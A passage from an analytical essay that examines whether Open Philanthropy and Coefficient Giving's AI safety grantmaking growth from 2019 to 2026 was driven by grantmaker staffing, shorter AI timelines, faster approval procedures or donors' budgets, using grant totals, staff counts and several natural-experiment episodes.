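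| About 2021 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Fully general AI | 2035 |
| December 2024 | A forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario | AGI | 2032 |
| April 2025 | The same forecaster | AGI | 2031 |
| July 2025 | The same forecaster | AGI | 2033 |

AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Cotra suspected that the Metaculus date was earlier than hers partly because its definition was weaker. Even so, these medians stayed within a few years of one another, while hers became a decade earlier between 2020 and 2022. At least part of her change brought her closer to a view some informed people already held.

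Other outsiders expected much slower progress. A survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky cited in 2021 implied that the chance of transformative AI would not reach 50 per cent until about 2060. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, predicted that the most expensive AI training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. According to a commenter in Yudkowsky's thread, Cotra's report had predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. Cotra, Open Philanthropy's main forecaster, expected slower progress than some AI safety specialists did, but much faster progress than the surveyed researchers or the superforecasters.

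Specialists' forecasts then moved back and forth. During 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved his median date for full automation of AI research from early 2032 to early 2034. In 2026 he raised his probability that it would happen by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. He explained the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, so he is not a complete outsider to AI safety philanthropy.

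AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records a similar move. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Berger noticed the same pattern of a possible lull in mid-2025 followed by faster progress in the winter. His organisation's technical giving more than tripled in 2025.

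Berger, Oehlsen and the specialists relied partly on the same evidence. Berger and the AI Futures Project both used METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time it would take a human expert. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses that measure and the companies' revenue, which Oehlsen also cited. It also gives reasons why long timelines are still possible. The leaders were therefore not alone in changing their view, but the agreement supports short timelines less strongly than it would if each person had worked from separate evidence.

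### Problems with dating a belief

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have ever published a forecast of its own, as distinct from those of its staff. The 2026 recruitment notice says that timelines "appear to be shortening" but gives neither the earlier estimate nor the current one. One commenter in Yudkowsky's thread thought it incoherent to speak of the organisation's beliefs at all, because its many staff disagreed and changed their minds.

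Publication dates are also a poor guide to when people formed their views. Tom Davidson had the basic argument of Open Philanthropy's 2023 model of AI takeoff speeds in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which about two people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared that open discussion would draw others into AI without persuading them of the risk. If that recollection is accurate, some influential advisers held such views years before outsiders could have known.

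The leaders gave most of their reasons after making the decisions. In March 2025, when he could already see how the field had developed, Berger described the 2024 technical budget as too slow. Oehlsen wrote about urgency after the large commitments of August 2026. Both may have remembered their reasons accurately, but people tend to make past decisions sound more orderly than they were, and outsiders cannot compare these accounts with what the leaders thought at the time.

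Berger noted in March 2025 that the organisation's grantmakers practise making and tracking predictions about the grants they approve. Its leaders could similarly write down their timelines and risk estimates when they set each year's budget. Publishing those notes would show far more reliably than the annual letters when the leaders changed their minds.

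## Did spending follow staff or beliefs?

If a shortage of grantmakers held AI grants back, spending should rise on the teams that hired, once the new staff have learned the work, and each grantmaker should go on moving about the same amount of money. If revised beliefs drove the growth, spending should rise after the leaders change their minds, in the work they have come to value more. That rise should happen even in years when few people join, so dollars per grantmaker should jump.

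| Year | Technical grantmakers | Technical grants | GCR grants | Beliefs on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 2 | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
| 2020 | Up to 3.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Cotra: 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
| 2021 | Up to 3.5, then none full-time | Unknown | Unknown | Karnofsky: at least 10% by 2036 |
| 2022 | None full-time, then 1 | $25 million to $62 million | Over 7 times the 2019 level | Cotra: 35% by 2036 |
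| 2023 | 1, then 2 from October | $25 million to $43 million | Little changed | None found |
| 2024 | Unknown | $40 million to $50 million | $198 million to about $350 million | Berger: AI matters more than he had thought |
| 2025 | 3 in November | $157 million | $416 million to about $556 million | Berger: timelines seem to have shortened |
| 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Over $1.15 billion expected | Berger and Oehlsen: early arrival looks more likely |

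The lower GCR totals for 2024 and 2025 add biosecurity to the AI commitments in Oehlsen's September update for Coefficient Giving. The higher totals draw on *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, in which Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected well over $500 million in AI and biosecurity grants in 2025, more than 60 per cent above 2024. Adding the governance team's $140 million to Oehlsen's figures gives about $556 million, which is consistent with that forecast. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside digest from 2026, put AI grants in 2025 at about $400 million from public grant lists alone, which is also more than Oehlsen's AI total. Her figures therefore probably leave out governance. Her description of them does not mention it, although one of her examples was a governance grant.

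### 2019 to 2022: seven times the grants, twice the staff

Berger reported that GCR grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. Each person was therefore moving about 3.5 times as much money as before. Logarithms offer a fair way to divide the growth between the two factors, because they turn multiplication into addition:

7 = 2 × 3.5

ln 7 = ln 2 + ln 3.5

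1.95 ≈ 0.69 + 1.25

The doubling of staff accounts for 0.69 of the 1.95 in logarithmic growth, or about 36 per cent. This share is the same whether staff or dollars per head rose first. Without logarithms, the order would matter. Grants rose from 1 unit to 7, a gain of 6. If staff doubled first, that added 1 unit, or 17 per cent of the gain. If dollars per head rose first, grants reached 3.5 units and the doubling added another 3.5, or 58 per cent. The 36 per cent figure slightly overstates the staff share, since Berger wrote "more than" sevenfold. Eightfold growth would lower it to 33 per cent.

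The 36 per cent figure does not show what would have happened without the hiring. If everyone was already working at full capacity, half the staff could have granted only half the money. If the total depended on how much the donors were willing to give, the smaller team could have granted all of it by making each grant twice as large.

The other 64 per cent covers everything that let each person move more money, including a lower standard, so it does not measure the effect of beliefs either. Berger wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made money look abundant and lowered his organisation's standard. In that period his organisation helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, which it later asked the owner to sell. Buying a building moves a lot of money per hour of staff time.

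The supply of projects was growing too. Berger estimated growth of about 50 per cent a year, which over all three years would multiply the supply by 3.4, almost exactly as much as dollars per head rose. The match may be a coincidence, and staff could count only the projects they had found. Still, a grantmaker with more good projects to choose from can approve more without searching harder.

Berger took the comparison between grants and staff as a sign that he had hired too slowly and missed opportunities. He may be right that a bigger team would have found more of them. But twice as many staff granted seven times as much money, so team size probably wasn't the main thing that determined spending.

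Changes in published beliefs do not explain spending in this period well either. In 2021, Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work throughout, gave the same minimum chance of transformative AI by 2036 as he had in 2016. Cotra and Carlsmith revised their estimates in 2022, when much of the growth may already have happened. If a change of mind caused the sevenfold rise, either the decision-makers did not publish it or it was about what grants could achieve.

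### 2023 to 2025: testing for a delay

When Berger said the 2023 GCR expansion was "more about staffing than funding", he meant that the staff had grown while the grants had not. Out of context, the remark could be mistaken for another claim that staff were the limit.

Spending stayed roughly flat in 2023, even though the teams hired and Cotra had already published much shorter timelines. The pause on new commitments and the long budget review may account for some of this. Otherwise, the staff and belief explanations fit 2023 only if spending responds after a delay.

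Hiring would probably take more than a year to increase grants. The joint hiring round opened in late September 2023 and was almost finished six months later. Most recruits would have started around the middle of 2024, needed some months to learn the work, and then spent one to six months on each full investigation. Their first full year was 2025. If staff were the limit, grants should have risen a little in 2024 and much more in 2025.

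The timing fits the staffing explanation. Technical grants rose modestly in 2024, at least on the staff's own figures, and then more than tripled. The size of the increase also fits surprisingly well for the division as a whole. In October 2023 the three AI teams and the five-person biosecurity team together had 20 people. Berger expected 10 to 15 hires, which would have enlarged the teams by 50 to 75 per cent. Rosenfeld and maura put the growth in GCR grants in 2025 at more than 60 per cent, so on these numbers dollars per person barely changed.

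This is the best numerical support for the staff explanation, but it is fragile. Berger's figure was a forecast, some of the hires may not have been grantmakers, and people also joined and left at other times. The growth rate is also uncertain. Excluding governance grants, AI and biosecurity grants more than doubled in 2025, from $198 million to $416 million.

The growth was also uneven in a way that staffing does not explain. Technical grants grew by a factor of 3.4 with a team of only three people. The governance team had five people in 2023 and kept hiring. If governance grants make up the difference between the two sets of totals, they were at most about $150 million in 2024, so they may hardly have grown by 2025. Berger had become more hopeful about technical research over this period and less hopeful about policy, so changed beliefs explain the difference between the teams better than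 hiring does. But the 2024 governance figure comes from subtracting one rounded total from another and could be much lower.

Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, about the same rate of growth as in the AI commitments that Oehlsen reported. The biosecurity team also had more posts in the 2023 hiring round than the technical and governance teams combined. This supports the staff explanation. It also weakens the idea that AI timelines alone drove the division's spending, but only slightly, because Berger noted in early 2025 that leading AI models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons.

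Figures for the whole organisation do not settle whether spending followed staff or beliefs. During 2024 it grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150, but the grants it recommended fell from more than $750 million in 2023 to $650 million. Cuts to global health giving could easily have outweighed a rise elsewhere. Over the previous two years, staff had more than doubled and total giving had nearly doubled, so dollars per employee fell slightly, while the GCR teams were granting far more per person. The relation between staff and spending depends heavily on which teams and years are compared.

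Allowing for a delay also makes a match easier to find, because almost any two series that rise over only a few years will match if the gap between them can be chosen afterwards. The delay seems to have been much shorter for the technical team than for the division. Jake Mendel wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, during the autumn 2025 hiring round, that he had joined the team a year earlier. Technical giving more than tripled during roughly his first year.

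### How the technical team tripled its grants

In November 2025 the technical team had only three grantmakers, according to Coefficient Giving's notice for that hiring round, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. If each grantmaker had moved the same amount of money in both years, growth from $46 million to $157 million would imply an average team of 0.9 people in 2024. The team was larger than that, since Nadeau alone counts as one person, and Cotra and Favaloro each worked on technical grants for part of the year.

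The average size of the team in 2024 is unknown. If the equivalent of 1.5 people worked on technical grants in 2024 and three in 2025, staff account for 56 per cent of the growth by the same logarithmic method. If there were two people in 2024, the share is 33 per cent, and if there were already three, it is zero. Even under the first assumption, which attributes the most growth to staff, dollars per grantmaker rose by about 70 per cent.

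With more than 200 grants in the year, each of the three would have handled about 67, at an average of less than $0.8 million. If each had 1,000 hours for investigation, they spent about 15 hours on a grant, while a typical applicant spends 20 hours applying. Investigations had probably become very quick, partly because of a new approval process, and other people probably helped. The capacity-building team often helps other teams with their grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, so more than three people may have worked on the $157 million in grants.

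The team could still have been short of staff in both 2024 and 2025, even though most of the change between those years came from something else. The November notice describes grantmakers "having to aggressively triage" promising proposals, and lists work that more people would make possible, such as reopening the request for proposals or spending more time with the largest grantees. A staff shortage can limit spending even after each person's output has tripled.

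In his annual letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger credited much of the rise to the request for proposals. The team issued the request because the leadership had concluded that safety research had become more tractable. But somebody also had to write it and assess the responses, which Cotra had not had time to do in 2023. The request therefore depended on both beliefs and staff time, and the yearly totals cannot separate their effects.

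### The rise in 2026

The AI commitments Oehlsen reported are on course to grow at least 2.8-fold, from $351 million in 2025 to more than $1 billion in 2026. No count of AI grantmakers exists for both years. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that about 70 people work on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. That figure probably includes managers and support staff, since a former grantmaker estimated that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

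If dollars per person had stayed level, AI teams with 70 people in 2026 would have had about 25 in 2025, and would have added about 45 within a year. The spring 2026 hiring round was for ten or more people, some of them in biosecurity, and the known rounds of late 2025 were smaller or had no stated target. Unadvertised hires could add a few more. It seems unlikely that the AI staff nearly tripled, so dollars per person probably rose sharply again.

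Most of the spring recruits could not have had much influence on spending in August, when Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, its largest monthly total of the year. Applications closed on 24 May. In its previous technical hiring round, Coefficient Giving had expected to make offers almost three months after the deadline. At that pace, the spring offers would have gone out in late August.

Existing staff recommended at least some of the biggest grants. According to Oehlsen, Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser recommended the $68 million for Epoch AI, while Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Muehlhauser and Mendel had worked at the funder since at least 2024, and Brewer was on the governance team by November 2025. In two investigations, these four people recommended about $140 million, more than three times the technical programme's total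 for 2024.

Only a weaker version of the staff explanation is consistent with this. People hired in 2024 and 2025 may have learned enough by 2026 to handle larger grants, and experienced staff may have had more time for those grants because newcomers took over smaller ones. If so, the spring 2026 hires should affect mainly the 2027 figures, but the multi-year grants of 2026 will make the 2027 total hard to interpret.

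Changes in belief fit the timing of the surge better than changes in staff. Berger described his change of mind in March, before the surge, and Oehlsen described hers in September, after it. But Berger's March letter also warned of little growth in AI giving in 2026, so he did not expect the surge even after changing his mind. If shorter timelines caused the surge, they did so through decisions he had not yet made or did not foresee.

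### Dollars per grantmaker

The available figures do not form one series, because they cover different groups and count different kinds of staff.

| Period | Group | Grants | People | Grants per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2023 | Technical grantmakers | About $25 million | 1 | About $25 million |
| 2023 | All Open Philanthropy staff | Over $750 million | About 110 | About $7 million |
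| 2024 | Technical grantmakers | $46 million | 1.5 to 3, assumed | $15 million to $31 million |
| 2024 | All Open Philanthropy staff | $650 million | 100 to 150 | $4 million to $6.5 million |
| 2025 | Technical grantmakers | $157 million | 3 | $52 million |
| 2026 | All AI safety staff | Over $1 billion expected | About 70 | About $14 million |

The technical team's $52 million is consistent with Coefficient Giving's statement that many GCR grantmakers move more than $50 million in their first year. The division's stated average of more than $10 million per grantmaker a year is consistent with the higher GCR total for 2025 if there were fewer than about 55 grantmakers. This is a loose check, and the outside estimate of $14 million per AI employee in 2026 is also consistent with the stated average.

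Muehlhauser's forecast in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* was higher. He predicted that a new AI grantmaker would move over $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million. At that rate, 10 to 33 grantmakers could move the whole $1 billion. Coefficient Giving might have about that many AI grantmakers, so his forecast is possible, but it would be odd if newcomers regularly moved several times as much as their more experienced colleagues do on average.

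Adding up the money each grantmaker moved would count some grants twice, such as the Epoch and Redwood grants, which each had two named recommenders. A new hire may also inherit renewals that a colleague would otherwise have handled. A grantmaker's total therefore overstates the effect of hiring them on spending, which is only the money that donors would otherwise have kept.

The 2024 hires allow a rough check. If there were 10 to 15 of them and they caused the entire 2025 rise in GCR grants, about $210 million to $220 million, each added $14 million to $22 million. That is far more than a salary but well below Muehlhauser's $30 million, even though it attributes none of the rise to changed beliefs, new procedures or longer-serving colleagues. Muehlhauser was writing about 2026, when grants were bigger, so his forecast may still prove right. But the comparison suggests that if a new hire's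 first-year total were unusually large, most of it would come from the size of the grants available that year.

Spending per grantmaker also leaves out the people who approve grants. In November 2025, Rosenfeld and maura named leadership capacity as an increasingly important bottleneck. They wrote that two of the division's team leads now thought not hiring a chief of staff earlier had been a serious mistake. If leaders' time was the limit, doubling the number of grantmakers could have little effect on spending, and spending could later jump when the leaders gained an assistant or delegated approvals.

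### Why the figures cannot settle the cause

There are too few years of data to tell whether spending followed staff or beliefs. Staff reported totals for technical spending for only four years, and the size of the technical team is known for just three of those. The AI portfolio has three yearly totals, one of them a forecast. At least five plausible causes all moved in the same direction, so no statistical method could estimate how much each contributed.

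Beliefs may also cause hiring. Suppose the leaders come to expect transformative AI sooner, hire grantmakers because of it, and spend more two years later. Spending would follow staff closely, and staff would be a real cause of the increase, but neither would have grown without the change in belief. The 2023 hiring round is a plausible example, because the review behind it cited the greater importance of AI as well as the collapse of FTX. Comparing years with equal staff would therefore miss the effect that beliefs had on spending through hiring.

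Shorter timelines can even reduce the amount of money each grantmaker gives out. They were partly why Muehlhauser's team moved toward creating organisations, its most labour-intensive work. This would make staff scarcer just as the leaders became keener to spend. Much larger grants seem to have outweighed this effect in the 2026 totals, but his team's figures for that year are not public.

Planned spending can also lead to hiring. Coefficient Giving wrote in November 2025 that it intended to expand its technical grants in 2026 and wanted more staff to make this possible. One would expect any organisation that had already decided to spend more, whatever its reason, to add staff before its grants rose.

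The supply of projects is another possible cause. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a public appeal, attributes most of the gaps in the field to a lack of promising applications to Coefficient Giving and other funders. More good applicants would raise spending even if the staff and their beliefs stayed the same. Some of those applicants trained on earlier grants, so part of the growth in 2026 may be a delayed result of work that grantmakers did years before.

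The donors' own plans may matter most, as their global health giving suggests. Coefficient Giving first allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, then raised the figure to $1 billion in July, a nearly sixfold increase within a year and faster growth than in AI giving. It has since committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) attributes the acceleration mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster. Coefficient Giving did not need many more grantmakers for this because GiveWell does most of the investigation, and funding for malaria nets was not a response to AI timelines.

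A rise in two such different areas suggests a shared cause in the donors' budget. Staff and beliefs were still relevant to AI grants, because the AI teams had to find projects and the leaders had to decide how much of the extra money AI should get. It is also easier to promise more money than to complete more grants. Reid reported that by the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded only about $373 million of grants that GiveWell had recommended that year.

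The donors' plans are also partly tied to AI. Reid expects much more money from other funders, and AI companies are a likely source of it. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes pledges by the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The commercial success of such companies also helped shorten Oehlsen's timelines. Their success thus makes a funder expect AI sooner and more donors to follow, and both are reasons to spend now.

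It may also make the existing donors richer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and other funders of AI safety have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and one commenter thought the chance of that might be 10 per cent or higher. Such a crash would probably both shrink the donors' fortunes and lengthen timelines. If AI grants then fell, it would be hard to tell whether donors were giving less because they had less money or because they had changed their minds.

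## Episodes in which staff, duties or procedures changed separately

Annual totals reflect so many causes that they are a poor guide to the effect of any one. On five occasions since 2021, however, the organisation lost staff, reassigned staff or changed its rules while some of the other possible causes stayed roughly the same. These episodes work as rough natural experiments.

### Fewer technical grantmakers, 2021 to 2023

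Departures in 2021 reduced the technical programme from about 3.5 people to no full-time staff, and from late 2022 Cotra was its only staff member. The donors stayed the same throughout, yet Cotra reported in *New roles on my team* that technical giving in 2022 and 2023 was considerably higher than in the several years before.

By her figures, dollars per grantmaker rose at least roughly 3.5-fold. If the team of 3.5 gave less than $25 million in a year, its members gave less than about $7 million each, while Cotra recommended about $25 million in under ten months of 2023.

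Several things made this possible. Karnofsky handled the bigger grants and, as co-chief executive, presumably had fewer people to persuade than an ordinary investigator. Bergal could build on the call for proposals that Beckstead had started before leaving. There was also more to fund, since most of Cotra's grants went to groups that did not exist before 2021 or to research that had only recently become feasible. The programme had also closed most of its older lines of funding, which probably left her with fewer renewals.

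Giving was clearly not proportional to headcount. A second grantmaker might still have added a good deal of giving in 2023, but probably less than another $25 million, because a grantmaker with more proposals than she can read will start with the largest and most promising, leaving smaller and less promising ones for the next person.

### Emergency grants after the FTX collapse

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 changed Cotra's duties, but the number of technical grantmakers stayed at one. Open Philanthropy's notice *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* covered Future Fund grantees who had never received their money and those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors.

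Open Philanthropy required very little paperwork. Applicants attached what they had already sent to the Future Fund. One applicant reported that the form asked for only two new descriptions, one of under 20 words and one of under 150, and later dropped both. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks, but warned that projects near its rising funding bar might take longer. It planned to apply the same standard as in its other longtermist programmes, with some allowance for the benefits of stability.

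Another funder had already chosen these projects, which should have saved some work, but they still took all of Cotra's time until late January 2023 and delayed the ordinary programme. This is good evidence that one person's hours limited what the technical programme could consider.

This episode is weaker evidence that the shortage reduced giving. The pause on most new longtermist commitments covered almost the same weeks and ended on 30 January. With a second grantmaker, the ordinary programme could have kept investigating grants, but most would still have had to wait for the new funding bar. Cotra's emergency work also resulted in funding, though nobody has published the amount. About five months later, a reader asked how many grants the notice had led to and what they were worth, but got no reply in the thread.

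### The technical call of 2025

The technical team's public call in early 2025 changed the procedure much more. According to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the team expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The team described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

The design saved staff time in several ways. The team listed 21 research areas it wanted to fund, favouring those its evaluators already knew. Applicants first submitted 300 words, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. For a small grant, some further information and a short video call would probably be enough. The team hoped to decide most cases within about two months. People who wanted to found a research organisation went through a slower process, with more checks and a higher standard.

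Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's annual letter that the team had also changed its approval process for this call so it could move faster. He did not say what changed, but he said other teams were considering something similar.

Technical giving that year came to $157 million across more than 200 grants, almost four times the amount planned for the call. The donors were the same, but the team had new members, its leaders were more confident in technical research, and some of the money probably went through other channels. Hiring alone cannot explain the rise, since the team still had only three grantmakers in November.

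The result helps explain why Favaloro had earlier found so few excellent projects ready for funding. The team may have accepted some projects that he would not have called excellent, but it is more likely that many researchers write a proposal only when a funder asks for one.

The approach adds work for operations staff, which is not counted in the grantmakers' own hours. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* pointed out that legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, whatever their size. Two hundred small grants therefore require much more of this work than twenty large ones.

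### The governance call closes

The governance team opened its first public call in 2024 and meant to keep the form open indefinitely, unless it ran short of staff. It closed the form on 25 January 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, it did so to put more staff time into finding and filling critical gaps in the field. The team's duties changed, but its size probably did not change much, although Hazell left at about the same time.

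Applicants to the call needed no more than an hour to describe a project they had already planned, and the team intended to answer all of them, normally within three weeks. Applicants whose ideas it liked then spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. First grants were usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year. The team generally discouraged plans for new organisations with broad aims.

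By 2026, however, large new organisations were among the team's top priorities. The call was badly suited to producing them, so the team might have moved some people off it even if it had been larger.

If staff time limits giving, moving that time to slower work should reduce giving in the short run, but Coefficient Giving expected its governance grants to keep growing in 2026. It has not published a total for the year, so outsiders cannot check this. The largest grant that the team's staff are known to have recommended since the closure, $68 million for Epoch AI, was a renewal. A few renewals of that size could keep the total up even if small grants fell sharply, and they would not be evidence of whether the search for founders was working.

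### Faster approvals in 2026

That spring, George Rosenfeld, deputy director of the GCR division, and his colleague Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up grantmaking across the division. In Coefficient Giving's September update, Oehlsen reported that investigations were shorter and that a typical grant now needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The division had also removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the bar.

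Two earlier guides for applicants show what it changed. Open Philanthropy described its process in early 2025, and Coefficient Giving described it again about a year later.

| Date | Usual time | Applicant's hours | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 1 to 3 months; a week or less for some grants; 6 to 9 months or more for complex ones | 2 to 10 | Senior leadership |
| Technical call, 2025 | About 2 months from application to decision | Unknown | Changed; details unknown |
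| Early 2026 | 1 to 3 months; 4 to 6 months for complex grants | About 20 | Manager and senior leadership |
| September 2026 | Shorter; no figure | Unknown | Usually one person besides the investigator |

The stated duration of complex investigations had already fallen before the spring project, while the applicant's share of the work had at least doubled. The later guide may just be more realistic, or grantmakers may have been saving their own time by asking applicants to do more.

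The new approval rule probably saves time for the investigator as well as the approver. Hazell wrote that grants which look obviously good to a specialist may not look obvious to a chief executive with many other responsibilities, and that explaining them internally was a big part of the job. The investigator has less explaining to do if a colleague who knows the subject can approve the grant. The word "active" suggests that other people can still object, even though their approval is no longer needed.

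Oehlsen's example of the new speed is an initial grant of $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after its first conversation with him. This must be an unusually favourable case, since Tsimerman has won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medal leaves little doubt about his mathematical ability, though it isn't evidence of whether he can run an institute. Open Philanthropy could already investigate in a week when a grant was small or urgent, or when it knew the recipient well. Such speed seems to be new for a large grant to a new organisation.

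The wait for the Tsimerman grant was twelve days, but a shorter wait does not necessarily mean less work. Several people may have set aside all their other work for it. If the reform had only cut the wait for a decision from four months to two, the division would have decided fourteen months' worth of cases in the year of the change. At the 2025 average of $29 million a month, that would have added about $58 million, less than a tenth of the expected rise in AI giving, with no further gain the following year.

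Only a cut in the hours spent on each grant would raise giving permanently. Oehlsen says the shorter investigations let each grantmaker handle more grants, but she gives no figure for hours or for the number of grants made in 2026. Without the number of grants, it is hard to separate the effect of faster work from that of larger grants. Budgets had also grown, and staff had started using AI tools to write up grants and calculate cost-effectiveness, although Berger had called this "early days" in March.

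### Whether the shortage was a choice

If Coefficient Giving could investigate less in 2026, it could arguably have done so in 2023, when Cotra was leaving plausible proposals unread. A funder that insists on careful investigation will run short of staff sooner than one that does not, and some other AI safety funders already used lighter methods. On this view, the shortage resulted partly from a standard that Coefficient Giving's leaders had set and were free to lower.

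The emergency form of 2022 and the one-week investigations show that Open Philanthropy knew how to work faster. It could also have shared the work with people outside the organisation. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post noted that funders in other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers, and the governance team's own call allowed for outside advisers. Berger says that Coefficient Giving already moves more money and makes more grants per employee than most philanthropies of its size that it could find data on. But that comparison covers the whole organisation, including very large grants made on GiveWell's advice, so it does not show that its AI teams were quick in 2023.

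A common defence of care is that mistakes cost more when the sums are large. This alone makes the change harder to understand, because grants were much larger in 2026 than in 2023. The defence is more convincing when it accounts for how much money was available. In the following invented example, a grantmaker has 1,000 hours and all grants are the same size.

| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per grant | 100 | 50 |
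| Grants investigated and approved | 10 | 20 |
| Share that turn out well | 80% | 60% |
| Good grants if money is plentiful | 8 | 12 |
| Good grants if there is money for only 10 | 8 | 6 |

Working quickly produces more good grants when money would otherwise go unspent, but fewer when bad grants displace good ones. Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen sharply by 2023 and it had raised its bar for grants, whereas by 2026 Good Ventures wanted to give faster. Caution in 2023 and speed in 2026 could therefore both have been right. But the fall in assets does not fully justify the earlier caution. Karnofsky had calculated in January 2023 that longtermist spending could roughly double, so lack of money did not force the AI teams to leave good proposals unread.

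The example also leaves out the harm that some bad grants do. With plentiful money, the quick grantmaker makes eight bad grants and the careful one makes two. If each bad grant does two-thirds as much harm as a good grant does good, the advantage of speed disappears. Another commenter cited Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which looks "fairly terrible" to them in hindsight, as a reason for caution in AI grantmaking. This is a fair warning about the stakes, but it supports longer investigations only if more work would have revealed the problem beforehand.

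Experience better explains the difference between the two years. In 2023, many of Cotra's applicants were new, and her senior colleagues had not yet agreed on how to treat new organisations. By 2026, Coefficient Giving had funded groups such as Epoch AI for years and could judge a renewal largely on what it already knew. It had already done some of the checking that it seemed to drop. This explanation does not cover Tsimerman's institute or Resolution, which were new, although their founders already had strong reputations.

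Speed had also become more valuable, because a six-month delay does more harm if transformative AI may be only a few years away. Reform also takes staff time. The 2026 project had two people to lead it, whereas in 2023 Cotra had nobody to take over her grants while she redesigned the system.

Muehlhauser argues that creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. As far as anyone can tell, this is true, and it explains why a team that investigates faster can still be short of people in 2026, but not why an ordinary application had to wait in 2023. The objection that leaders could have eased the shortage somewhat by changing the rules earlier is therefore largely right for renewals and small research grants. It is weaker for new organisations, because much of the work is finding a founder, and removing an approval step does not shorten that.

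### Existing grantees or new organisations

In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise much in 2026 because some teams would be seeding organisations for growth in 2027 and 2028. By September, that year's total was on course to nearly triple.

Coefficient Giving encouraged existing grantees to plan for more computing power and higher salaries, but its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organisation. Berger's warning was based on the assumption that new organisations can use little money at first. Resolution was an exception because Irving was already planning large-scale research. A grant to a new organisation of that size can move as much money per hour of staff time as a generous renewal.

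The failed forecast also helps narrow down the causes of the surge. Between March and August, procedures changed, the biggest grants became larger, and the donors may have approved more money. These changes explain the timing better than new staff or new beliefs do, although the beliefs may be why the leaders made them.

The two kinds of grant are less distinct than Berger's choice implies, because an existing organisation can use a renewal to fill a gap without anyone having to find a founder. In a reply to Muehlhauser's post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker described renewals in which staff suggest new work or help with important hires. Abbey Chaver, for instance, worked closely with the grantee Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security, and Heron started new programmes to address them.

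Creating grantees carries its own risk. Berger worried about funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. A funder that backs any proposal above its bar makes more use of what grantees know. A commenter who had done some work at a start-up incubator thought that founding one project yourself is usually more effective than getting others to found a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision and to find someone able who is not already doing something as good. This would support Scher's suggestion that grantmakers might do better to start the missing projects themselves.

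### Evidence on the quality of grants

None of these comparisons shows whether the additional grants were good. The least favorable evidence is that the leadership was disappointed with its earlier technical grants, as Berger reported in March 2025. Staff had made those grants before the faster procedures existed, so slow investigation did not guarantee good results.

The favourable evidence is mostly selected examples. Berger's main one is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a students' side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. But it accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and many people who get through such selection might have entered the field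 anyway. Berger also disclosed that his wife works there.

He gave another example from 2024, when the technical team spent about $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of these tests by early 2025. This shows that the grants paid for tests that were useful to the people who needed them, but not that the grants reduced any risk.

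Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish, and acknowledges that he is asking readers to trust him. His claim may well be true of policy work, but it also means that outsiders mainly see successes and cannot compare them with the number of grants that achieved nothing.

Coefficient Giving does not normally require written reports from grantees, which saves time but leaves outside evaluators little to read. If the organisation published how its grantmakers' recorded predictions turned out, readers could compare grants from before and after the spring of 2026. It could also fully investigate a random sample of the quickly approved grants afterwards, to see how often this would have changed the decision.

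## Other funders and the organisations that seek grants

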